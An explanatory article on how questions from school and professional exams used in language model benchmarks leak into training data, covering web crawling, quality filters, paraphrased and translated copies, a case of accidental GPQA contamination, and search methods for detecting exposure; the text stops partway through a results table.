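# Contamination risk in AI evaluations built from school examinations

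## Exam-based benchmarks and what contamination means

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it copied from the web, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. A good deal of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the next stage, called post-training, developers use instructions, worked examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into a system that answers questions.

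Researchers test what a model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Several of the best-known benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that teachers and examination boards wrote for people. Many of those questions were on the web before researchers tested models on them, so a model may have learned from the same questions it is later tested on. Researchers call this contamination. It makes a high score hard to interpret, because the score may reflect ability, memory of the test, or both.

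### From a question to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) set out a scoring procedure that is still in use. The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions, the test question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability counts as its choice. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the answer key, and random guessing scores about 25%. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on an openly documented search model, scores its models the same way, with five solved examples.

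Models that write out their reasoning need a different last step, in which a program extracts the chosen letter from the response. The procedure can change a score substantially. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a set of algebra word problems rose from 40.6% to 73.2% when it was asked to reason step by step. Two scores on the same test are therefore comparable only if the procedure was the same, whatever the model had seen in training.

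### Why researchers borrowed school exams

The first attraction of exam questions was that they were written by teachers, whose job is to find out whether a pupil has understood something. Earlier reading tests for machines relied on crowd workers or on automatic methods, such as deleting a word from a sentence and asking the machine to supply it, and the results were noisy. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) reports that people reached only 82% on one such test, the Children's Book Test.

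Marking is also easy and objective, because each answer is a letter that can be checked against a key and nobody has to judge an essay. Zhong and colleagues removed every question that would have needed a human marker. Relying on such questions assumes that picking the right option is a fair proxy for the wider abilities people care about.

Exams also come with human results. For US medical licensing questions, Hendrycks and colleagues cited an accuracy of around 87% for test-takers at the 95th percentile. Comparisons between models and these results are only approximate, because the test-takers did not take the benchmark itself. Hendrycks and colleagues made "an educated guess" for exams without published figures, and Zhong and colleagues estimated several of their human scores by rescaling exam marks to a maximum of 100.

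Contamination risk starts with the scarcity of good exam questions. For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) had to search for months because most examination boards release only a few practice tests. Benchmark builders mostly used questions that were free online, where web crawlers could also collect them.

### Five exam-based tests

RACE is a reading test of 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues collected the exams from three public websites. About 70% of the questions come from high-school exams. The passages include news, stories, advertisements and biography, written in simpler English than a newspaper's because the pupils were learning it as a foreign language. Lai and colleagues released most of the collection as training material and set aside 4,934 questions for testing.

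The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), by Clark and colleagues, contains 7,787 science questions for US school grades 3 to 9. Some come from state tests, such as those in Massachusetts and New York, but about two thirds come from a single unnamed content partner. The researchers ran two simple programs on every question, one that searched a web corpus for a matching sentence and one that counted which words tend to occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set, and most later work reports results on this set.

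MMLU, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, the US medical licensing exam and Advanced Placement courses.

*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark for Chinese, with 13,948 questions in 52 disciplines at middle-school, high-school, college and professional level. To reduce the risk of contamination, the team avoided the national exams, whose questions circulate widely, and used mock papers and small local exams instead, mostly from PDF or Word files. They also keep the answers to the test questions private.

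AGIEval deliberately uses official exams that large numbers of people take. Its 8,062 questions come from the Chinese college entrance exam (the Gaokao), the American SAT and law school admission test, Chinese civil service and lawyer qualification exams, graduate admission tests and mathematics competitions. Zhong and colleagues took many of the questions from earlier benchmarks, so the same question can appear in two or three public datasets.

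All five were hard for machines when they appeared. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares six recent frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on MMLU, C-Eval, the Challenge Set of ARC and one part of AGIEval.

| Test | Best model in the original paper | Human reference point | Li and colleagues, October 2026: range (median) |
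|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44.1% (2017) | 94.5%, estimated ceiling | not included |
| ARC, Challenge Set | 27.1% (2018) | none given | 91.4–97.5% (95.5%) |
| MMLU | 48.9% (2020) | 89.8%, estimate for experts | 87.5–94.4% (92.5%) |
| C-Eval | 66.4% (2023, no solved examples) | none given | 83.1–94.7% (93.6%) |
| AGIEval | 61.3% (2023) | 67% average, 91% top test-takers | one part only: 89.0–94.1% (91.0%) |

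AGIEval includes AQuA-RAT, the 254 algebra problems on which step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 so much, and Li and colleagues tested that set separately. Reports on small open models still use the whole English half of AGIEval. The best of these models in *Think Twice* (2026) scores about 60%, but they are base models, which have had no post-training, and we can infer little from their scores about frontier models.

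The leading models now score so near the maximum on MMLU, C-Eval and ARC's Challenge Set that these tests no longer separate them, a condition called saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Harder successors are also becoming saturated. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the models compared in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) score between 86.0% and 91.0%. Saturation makes contamination more of a problem because when two models differ by a single point, a small advantage from having seen some of the questions is enough to swap their order.

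### The parts of an item

Here, an item is one test question together with its answer options and, in reading comprehension, the passage it refers to. Lai and colleagues print a sample from RACE that shows these parts.

In the passage, a mail coach stops in an English village at a time when the recipient pays for a letter. A girl called Alice Brown looks at an envelope, hands it back and says she cannot afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her. She then admits that she doesn't need the letter, because her fiancé Tom had arranged to mark the envelope with a cross if he was well and a circle if he had found work. The gentleman is Sir Rowland Hill, who goes on to propose a cheap stamp that the sender buys. The government accepts his plan, and the first stamp, the "Penny Black", comes out in 1840.

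Five questions follow, so the story yields five items with a shared passage. The second asks why the girl handed the letter back, and offers four options:

- A. she did not know whose letter it was
- B. she had no money for the postage
- C. she did not want to open it
- D. she already knew what was in it

The correct option is D. Test designers call the wrong options distractors, and B is a good one because it is exactly what Alice tells the mailman. A reader has to follow the story to its end to rule it out. The answer key for all five items is the string ADABC.

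Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) state in *EMBRACE* that such an item must use correct language, have a correct answer in the key and incorrect distractors, and be impossible to answer without reading the passage. They checked the 3,498 questions in RACE's high-school test set and found that a considerable number failed at least one of these requirements. Even the Penny Black sample has this problem, since its fourth question asks who thought of using stamps, and anyone who knows some postal history can pick Sir Rowland Hill without reading the passage.

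A correct answer to a reading question without the passage can suggest that the model memorized the test. On the SAT's English questions, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 88.8% with the passages and 51.0% without them, about twice the rate of guessing. Memory of the test could explain the score without passages, but so could general knowledge or answer options whose wording gives the answer away. That score also depends on how the model is prompted, since it dropped to 25.2% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning.

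Flaws in the answer key can also help detect contamination. Lai and colleagues judged that 94.5% of a sample of RACE questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer, which is the source of the ceiling in the table. Guessing on the rest would add a point or two. A score well above that would be odd, because the model would have to agree with the examiners on questions where the text gives no grounds for their choice.

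### Three claims that people run together

"The model has seen the test" can mean at least three things.

1. **The item was in the training data.** This is exposure: the presence of a test item, or a close variant, in the text the model learned from. Contamination is exposure of test items, whether or not it changed the score.
2. **The model remembers the item.** Training left enough of a trace in the parameters for the model to reproduce some of the item, such as the next line of the passage or the letter in the answer key.
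3. **The score is higher because of it.** This is inflation: the part of a score that is due to exposure and would vanish on equally hard unseen items.

Each of these can be true without the next. Suppose a crawler copied a page with the Penny Black story, its questions and its answers, and that page appeared once among billions in the model's training data. Given the story's opening lines, the model writes a different story about a different village, because it has not memorized the item despite being trained on it.

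Suppose dozens of exercise sites carried the page, and the model can reproduce both the story and the answer to the second question, D. This may still not raise its score, because the passage is in the prompt, Alice explains the envelope trick in plain words, and a competent model would have chosen D anyway.

Contamination inflates a score only on items that the model would otherwise get wrong. The fifth question is about what the high postage led to. The answer in the key is C, that people tried their best to avoid paying it, but D, that receivers refused to pay for letters, is tempting because a receiver in the story does refuse. If a weaker model would otherwise choose D but picks C because it has memorized the key, it gains a mark that it would not earn on a fresh question of the same difficulty.

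A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the model. Let *f* be the share of a test's items with exposure, *p* the accuracy on those items, and *q* the accuracy the same model would have had on them without exposure. Then

inflation = *f* × (*p* − *q*).

Suppose a model has seen 20% of the items on a test, and this exposure raises its accuracy on them to 95%. Its score on the whole test rises by nine points if its unaided accuracy, *q*, is 50%, but by only one point if *q* is 90%. Nobody can observe *q* directly for a model that has already seen the items.

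The published evidence fits this separation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM, two early large models, compared scores on exposed items with scores on a clean subset, the items for which they found no exposure. The gaps were mostly small, which suggests little inflation if the two groups of items were equally hard. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch, with and without text from four benchmarks, including MMLU. Exposure raised the scores on all four. Deliberately adding test text to the training data can therefore inflate scores, even though the exposure found by the GPT-3 and PaLM developers appears to have had little effect.

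Evidence for or against one of these claims therefore does not settle the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had memorised their questions by checking whether it did best in the subjects where the wording was most predictable to it. It did not, and they concluded that it had not memorised the exact questions. But they compared averages for whole subjects, a method that could easily miss a few hundred memorised questions among some 14,000. The comparison also does not show whether the questions were in the training data.

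Contamination can inflate a model's score even if the model can't recite the item, or even a single sentence of its passage. When the score depends only on which of four letters the model gives the highest probability, a slight memory of the item is enough if it raises the probability of the correct answer, say D, above that of B.

### Kinds of exposure and kinds of copy

What the model saw of an item matters as much as whether it saw it. In question-only exposure, the question was in the training data without its correct answer. In question-and-answer exposure, the two appeared together. (Ravaut and colleagues speak of input contamination and input+label contamination.)

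Exam material often separates questions from answers. An answer key such as ADABC is meaningless on its own, and if it is on a different page from the Penny Black questions, a crawler can collect both and still leave the model with little to connect them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most MMLU questions came from PDFs or websites with questions and answers on separate pages. A forum thread in which a pupil gives the wrong letter also counts as question-only exposure, and could lower a model's score. C-Eval keeps its test answers private, which prevents its own files from causing question-and-answer exposure on the test questions but doesn't affect copies of the original mock papers elsewhere on the web. One search that Ravaut and colleagues cite found matching web text for 47% of C-Eval, despite its builders' precautions.

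Text that merely contains the relevant fact does not count as exposure. One question in ARC's Easy Set asks which property of air a barometer measures, and Clark and colleagues found several web sentences stating that barometers measure air pressure. A model that learned the answer from those sentences has learned some science, which is what the test is meant to measure. Exposure is harder to judge when a study guide restates an exam question almost word for word as a fact.

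Copies also differ in how closely they follow the original. A verbatim copy repeats the wording, though layout and punctuation may differ. A paraphrased copy keeps the meaning but changes the words, as in "Why did Alice return the envelope to the postman?" If the copy also shuffles the options, so that the right answer moves from D to A, a model that memorized the letter is misled, but one that memorized the answer's content still benefits.

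Some translated copies of exam items are benchmarks themselves. AGIEval contains both the Chinese version of LogiQA, a set of civil service questions, and its English translation. MMMLU consists of MMLU in 14 languages. A search for shared runs of words will miss translated copies, but models' knowledge transfers quite well between languages. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the median score for frontier models is 92.5% on MMLU and 88.6% on MMMLU. An answer that a model learned from a Chinese exam site could plausibly help it with the English version of the same item.

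## How exam questions and answers reach training data

Exam questions get into training data in two ways. Web crawlers copy them from sites where teachers and pupils share them, and developers add them deliberately as practice in answering questions. A crawler can pick up a test question without anyone making a mistake. Developers who add practice questions normally intend to leave out the test questions, but a case from July 2026 shows how easily this can fail.

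### From the classroom to the crawl

Suppose a teacher writes the Penny Black story, its five questions and an answer key for a school exam. Someone later posts the paper on a website where teachers share practice material. A pupil assigned it as homework types the second question into a homework-help site, and somebody replies that the answer is D because Tom had told Alice what the signs meant. Another pupil makes flashcards with a question on one side and the correct option on the other.

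A model can learn more from these copies than from the original. The teachers' site may keep the answer key separate from the questions, but the homework site and the flashcards put the answer right next to the question, sometimes with an explanation. A model that would otherwise have seen only the questions may therefore see the answers too. Copying also changes the wording, because pupils shorten questions, mistype them and leave out the wrong options.

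*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English models, documents a real page of this kind. The practice site indiabix.com has a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site's content is in DCLM, a large public collection of filtered web text that went into the training data of the openly documented model OLMo 2. Students gathered MMLU's questions from free websites, so these questions may have come from indiabix.com rather than been copied there later, but the training text is the same either way.

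After a crawler saves a page, a program strips out the menus and layout and keeps the text. Developers now do the same with PDFs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists several large collections of PDF text among the training data of Soofi S, a model built by a German consortium. An exam paper that exists only as a PDF can therefore end up in training data too.

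Developers then remove duplicates, which should thin out the copies of a popular exam paper. Godey and colleagues started from English web text that had lost 80% of its volume to this step. But to avoid losing valuable content, they then gave documents extra weight in proportion to their original number of copies, which would favor a much-copied exam page. Duplicate removal also compares whole documents, so two pages containing the same question can both survive if the text around it differs.

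Some developers also search their data for known test questions and delete what they find, although such searches miss many copies. Godey and colleagues decided not to do this. They weren't sure it was in their interest, because they expected readers to compare their models with others whose developers had not cleaned their data thoroughly, or had not disclosed it.

### RACE was public before it was a benchmark

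The three free Chinese websites that Lai and colleagues used for RACE gave them a raw collection of 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions. The team then removed

- questions in the wrong format, for example with more or fewer than four options
- passages and questions that relied on images or tables
- questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", since the plain text had lost the underlining and the paragraph breaks
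- duplicate passages.

One of the sites, xkw.com, stored its answers as images. The team read them with two character-recognition programs, tesseract and ABBYY FineReader, and discarded every answer on which the two disagreed. The task was easy because the programs only had to distinguish between the printed letters A, B, C and D.

The 27,933 remaining passages are about a fifth of what the team had downloaded. Duplicates account for only part of the loss, since the format rules, images and unreadable answers also led to removals. Lai and colleagues don't report how many passages each step removed.

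RACE's questions and answers were on public websites before RACE existed. A model may therefore have been trained on RACE's test items even if its developers never used the RACE files, and deleting those files from the training data leaves the original web pages in place. The same is true of any new benchmark made from old exams. A training cutoff earlier than the benchmark's release date rules out exposure through the benchmark's own files, but not through the exam papers.

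The site determines what a model could learn from these pages. An ordinary text crawl of xkw.com would have collected passages and questions without the answer key, which is question-only exposure. Lai and colleagues mention no obstacle to extracting answers from the other two sites, so the answers there were probably plain text. The sites also had over 420,000 questions that were not included in RACE. Some of these may have been about RACE passages, so a crawled page could contain a RACE passage followed by questions that are not in the benchmark.

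### Why quality filters favour exam pages

Much of the web is advertising, spam and fragments, so developers use filters to find the better pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes a common method, in which a large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running that model on billions of pages would cost too much, so a much smaller model learns to imitate its ratings. The developer then keeps the pages that the smaller model scores above a threshold, such as 3. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, was built with this type of filter, and the developers of Llama 3 and SmolLM3 have also used learned filters.

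A page's style, as well as its content, can affect whether it passes such a filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With each of the three filters they tried, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed the threshold of 3 only after the rewrite. They did not test exam pages.

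Exam pages have both the content and the form that these filters select for. FineWeb-Edu's ratings are based on how useful a text is for teaching in schools, and a question with a worked solution fits that description well. DCLM's developers trained their filter to tell ordinary web text from two kinds of good example: synthetic instructions with responses, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Godey and colleagues suspect that this makes the filter favour a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, which is also the form of a solved exam question.

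They tested this with an experiment. They had found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, against 1% for its predecessor, and wanted to know whether filtering could explain the increase. They took 35 benchmark questions:

- 15 from MMLU, three each from anatomy, computer security, high-school geography, moral scenarios and college physics
- 10 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems
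- 10 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The team turned each question into a separate document with the question, any answer options and the solution. They mixed these 35 documents into 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four filters rank all 100,000 by quality. The filters were DCLM's, FineWeb-Edu's, the team's own, and one that the developers of the first OLMo had used to find textbook-like text.

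DCLM's filter put every MMLU and GSM8K document in the top 5%. These 25 documents make up 0.025% of the collection. If a developer keeps only the top 5%, or 5,000 documents, all 25 remain and make up 0.5% of the training set, twenty times their original share. FineWeb-Edu's filter also ranked the test questions high, though less consistently. The team's own filter, trained on ratings for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably raise their ranking.

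The experiment is small, and its documents were unusually tidy. A real exam page also has navigation text, adverts and perhaps a dozen other questions, so it might rank lower. A filter can't add a test question that the crawler never collected. But a high rank can also increase how many times a document appears in training, because developers often repeat their best text. In the first phase of training Soofi S, documents from the top quality tiers appeared two to six times, and documents from the medium tier were left out.

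The way developers choose training data is also somewhat circular. Godey and colleagues trained small models on four candidate datasets and kept the two datasets whose models did best on five benchmarks, including both halves of ARC. This method clearly favors text that resembles exam questions, even if the text contains no test questions.

A search of the filtered collections themselves gives less cause for concern. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, sampled up to a million documents from each of four collections and searched them for runs of 13 consecutive words (13-grams) that also occur in the items of 12 benchmarks. For nine benchmarks, including ARC, they found matches for fewer than 0.3% of items in every sample. The other three had their highest match rates in FineWeb-Edu: 11.25% for BoolQ, 4.91% for SciQ and 1.39% for MMLU.

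BoolQ had the largest figure in the search, but this is little evidence that its answers leaked, because the matches were with its passages. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, which the model gets as part of the test. A copy of the passage on the web doesn't contain the "yes" or "no". Kim and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to SciQ, a set of science questions, or to MMLU. The models they trained on FineWeb-Edu scored highest on both, and they could not rule out that leaked items had helped.

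The same caution applies to RACE. Its passages average 322 words, its questions 10 and its options 5, with about three and a half questions per passage. Roughly three quarters of the words are therefore in the passages, so a 13-word match is more likely to come from a passage than from a question and its answer. Such a match may mean that the whole exam page is in the training data, but someone has to check the page to find out.

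It is unclear how far these counts confirm the twentyfold estimate. MMLU matches are nearly four times as frequent in FineWeb-Edu as in C4, an older web collection, which is consistent with the idea that educational filters raise the share of exam questions. In DCLM, matches are less than twice as frequent as in C4, even though DCLM's filter had ranked the hidden questions highest. The collections differ in more than their filters, and a million documents is a small sample of any of them.

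### Exam questions as practice material

Exam questions also reach models because dataset builders published some of them for training. RACE's training split has 87,866 questions, about 90% of the total, because researchers in 2017 expected to train a model on a task before testing it. A developer today can turn each question into an instruction-tuning example, with the passage and question as the prompt and the correct option as the response.

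Using a training split in this way is not exposure as long as the test questions are left out. But it gives the model practice with the same format, the same kinds of distractor and the habits of the same examiners, which may raise its score on the test split by more than its reading has improved. However, when Godey and colleagues continued training one version of their model on a mixture with more and more instruction data, including the training splits of some benchmarks, they were surprised to find that its results hardly improved.

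Developers no longer save instruction examples, which can include exam-style questions, for post-training. These examples made up 3.5% of the text mixture in the first phase of Soofi S's training and 8.5% in the second. In the second phase, called annealing, the developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters and switch to their best text. A model that has had no post-training may therefore already have been trained on many exam-style questions.

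Published questions are limited in number, so developers have language models write variations on them. Droste and colleagues cite two other openly documented models trained on similar material. Olmo 3's training data includes paraphrased questions from benchmark training sets, and Nemotron 3's includes synthetic text generated from benchmark questions. If a test question is among the originals, searching the training data for its exact wording is unlikely to find the rewritten version.

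*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls such rewrites semantic duplicates, which are training examples with the same meaning as a test item. It reports high rates of contamination in Olmo 3, based on screening 1% of the pre-training data and all of the fine-tuning data. The screening compared numerical representations of meaning, so the rate depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same question. Similarity also doesn't show whether a duplicate is a rewrite of the test item or a question that another teacher wrote independently about the same fact.

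### The paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

The Soofi S team made a dataset called QA-base for the annealing phase. It was supposed to contain only paraphrased questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. It was about 0.05% of the text available for that phase.

QA-base mistakenly included GPQA's test questions because of a label. All of GPQA's questions are for testing, but Hugging Face, the site from which most developers download public datasets, labels a dataset "train" by default if it is published as a single set. The program that assembled QA-base chose its data by label, so it took the GPQA questions. QA-base contains paraphrased versions of them in English and machine-translated German.

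According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), people outside the project noticed the GPQA questions in the published dataset within days of the outlet's first coverage of the release on July 13. By July 24, the consortium had issued a revised report that explained the error. An audit found the same problem with the TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling benchmarks. The team had not reported scores on these, but disclosed the problem so that others would not take Soofi S's results on them at face value.

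The team had been tracking the model's benchmark scores during training and saw nothing unusual. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA that developers often report, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 points on the science and maths part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of paraphrased test material slowly inflates scores in a way that looks just like real improvement.

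It is unknown how much of the 11-point gain was inflation, because there was no second training run without the GPQA questions. In the original results, as The Decoder reported them, Soofi S led Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. It led by only 1.1 points on the science and maths part of MMLU and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. A large lead on only the contaminated test suggests inflation but doesn't prove it, because the two models' training data also differed in other ways.

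The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. According to The Decoder, the ranking did not change. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the overall results. These steps did not change the model, which had already learned from the GPQA questions.

The team now addresses the cause of the contamination by checking every dataset against a list of genuine training splits, based on each benchmark's original publication. They also screen the final data for word sequences that occur in their tests, but this would probably have missed the GPQA questions, which were paraphrased and partly in German.

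Outsiders could find the error only because the consortium had published QA-base. A developer that keeps its training data private could misread the same label, see the same smooth rise in its scores, and never learn of the mistake.

### Translated copies

QA-base contained German versions because the team ordered them, but translation can also be a routine step in preparing web text. Nemotron-CC, one of the main sources for Soofi S, includes English translations of high-quality pages in other languages. If a Chinese exam page passes the quality filter, its questions could enter the training data in English, in wording that no one has published.

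In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, then tested them in English to see whether a translated copy can raise a score. All four improved as the share of translated test questions rose from none to all. Mistral went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two common checks for memorised text, applied in English, gave little or no sign of the contamination.

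The experiment shows that the effect can carry over from one language to another, but it does not measure how large the effect is in ordinary training, where a translated exam page would be one among billions. Part of the gain may also come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. This is a particular concern for Gemma, which initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

On XQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a given passage, two models improved, one fluctuated, and Mistral's score fell sharply when it was trained on all of the Arabic material. Abbas and colleagues point out that earlier exposure to a question matters less in XQuAD than in MMLU, because XQuAD supplies the passage. RACE also supplies the passage, so MMLU's gains are a poor guide to how training on a translated copy would affect scores on a reading test.

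## Searching training text and the web for test questions

The most direct check for contamination is to search a model's training text for the test's questions. The checker chooses the text to search, normalises it so that trivial differences don't hide a match, decides which part of each item to look for, sets a threshold for counting an item as exposed, and reads a sample of the matches. Published exposure rates for the same test can differ twentyfold, largely because researchers make these choices differently.

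### Choosing and normalising the text

Ideally, the checker searches all of the model's training data, including the post-training data. Few developers publish this data, so outsiders usually search a substitute, such as DCLM, raw pages from Common Crawl, or the live web through a search engine. A match in a substitute means that a crawler could have collected the question, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. Finding no match doesn't prove that the question was absent from the training data.

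Even a developer may search more text than the model learned from. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared their tests with all of their filtered Common Crawl text, although they trained on only 40% of those documents. Before training, they had tried to remove every run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, along with some of the surrounding text. A programming error left long documents such as books untouched, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

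Claims that a dataset is clean also need careful reading. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of web text translated into 36 languages. Its developers removed matches to test questions from the English documents they used in their own training comparison, but not from the collection they released. Anyone who trains on the released version has to search it again.

Normalising removes differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Brown and colleagues put everything in lower case, dropped the punctuation and split the text at spaces. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training collection built mainly from permissively licensed text, standardised the character codes, converted the text to lower case, split it into words and removed very common ones such as "the". It then formed 13-word runs from the remaining words and discarded boilerplate, exam instructions and any run that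 also occurred in the benchmark's training split.

That last step would be useful for RACE, whose training and test questions come from the same kinds of exam and share many phrases. But removing common words makes a short question even less likely to contain a full run of thirteen words, because thirteen of the remaining words may span twenty or more words of the original.

### What to match, and how much of it

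For a question without a passage, checkers usually search for the question itself, because an answer option may be a single word or number. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, counted an MMLU item as found only if a document contained the question and one of its options. This rule excludes many chance matches, but the option on the page could be a wrong one. To show question-and-answer exposure, a checker has to find the correct answer next to the question. If the page gives the answers only in a key at the bottom, such as ADABC, a text search won't connect the letters to the questions.

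Thresholds vary widely in strictness. Brown and colleagues called an item "dirty" if it shared even one run of words with any training document. For ordinary language tests, the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the test's items. They deliberately flagged too many items so that the remaining ones were very likely to be clean.

*Hubble* (2025) used a much stricter rule. It inserted texts into the training data to study memorisation, which required an exact count of the copies. Texts of up to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) had to match in full. For longer texts, a document had to contain a run of consecutive tokens half as long as the text, such as 200 tokens from a 400-token passage. Such a match is almost certainly a real copy, but the rule misses shorter excerpts.

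Other teams measure how much of an item occurs in the training text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts an item as contaminated if a certain share of its tokens lie within 8-token runs that also occur in the training data. Meta set this threshold separately for each test. On MMLU-Pro, so many items matched even at high thresholds that Meta could not make a good estimate of the effect on scores. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a family of Basque language models, gives the overlap at several run lengths, based on the length of the test's items, instead of using a single cut-off. Runs of one to five words matched most often, because many of them are common phrases.

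Only reading the matches can show whether they contain test questions. Latxa's developers used a test made from Basque public service exams, which name many laws, plans and government offices. Official documents contain the same names, so a search can find long shared phrases even when nobody has copied a question. By reading matches, Brown and colleagues confirmed that 132 of the 273 pronoun puzzles in a test called Winograd were in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the one used for testing.

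A small random sample of matches is enough to detect a high rate of false ones. If a checker reads 50 randomly chosen matches and all are genuine, the share of false matches is probably below 6%.

### Four matching methods compared

| Method | An item counts as found if | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word matching | it shares one run of 13 words with a document | one quoted sentence can flag a long passage; short questions contain no such run |
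| 50-character matching | most of its 50-character strings occur in the text | a few changed words can hide a copy |
| Token-level matching | a set share of its tokens lies in short runs that occur in the text | common phrases can add up to a match |
| Embedding search | a judge confirms that one of the texts closest in meaning is a copy | expensive; many close texts are independent questions |

Embedding search compares meaning rather than wording, so it is the only one of the four methods that can find thorough paraphrases and translations. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how close two lists are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

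*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* shows that the texts most similar to a test item are not always duplicates, so they still need to be checked. The researchers found the texts in Olmo 3's training data most similar to each test item and had a language model classify a sample of them. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found many exact duplicates and a few reworded ones, but most of the other close texts were far simpler puzzles of the same type. For MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the matches.

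Some developers now combine methods. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small model for robots and cars, searched their pre-training text for runs of five words, giving rare words more weight. For each candidate document they calculated

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

An item counted as contaminated if the score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5, and people checked borderline cases. The team used embedding search only on the much smaller set of instruction examples. Pairs with similarity above 0.8 went to a language model and then to a person, who accepted a match only if both texts had the same meaning and tested the same thing.

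On the items that passed both searches, the model scored 0.3 points lower on C-Eval, 1.7 lower on GSM8K and 1.0 higher on MMLU-Pro than on the full tests. These differences are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the number of items removed. If a search removes only 2% of a test, the score can't change by more than two points, however much the model had memorised.

### Infini-gram mini

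Searching a large collection for thousands of strings requires an index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a type that biologists use for DNA sequences. It stores the text in a compressed, rearranged form that a program can search without reading it from start to finish. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text. In 99 days on a single machine, the team indexed 83 terabytes: the Pile, a training collection from 2020; DCLM-baseline, the filtered version of DCLM; and seven Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025. With the index, counting how often a string occurs takes seconds.

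To check an item, the program cuts it into overlapping windows of 50 characters, with a new window starting at each word. It then looks up every window and calculates the share that occurs at least once in the collection:

η = windows found / all windows.

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% to just under 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. The windows can be in different documents. For most tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the question, but for reading tests they searched for the passage. They checked at most 1,000 items per test, so the rates for a large test such as MMLU have a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

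The team then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the dirty items into four types. For each item, they gave the model about 850 characters of text around the window that was rarest in the collection.

| What the text contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and correct answer, as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the correct answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
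| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

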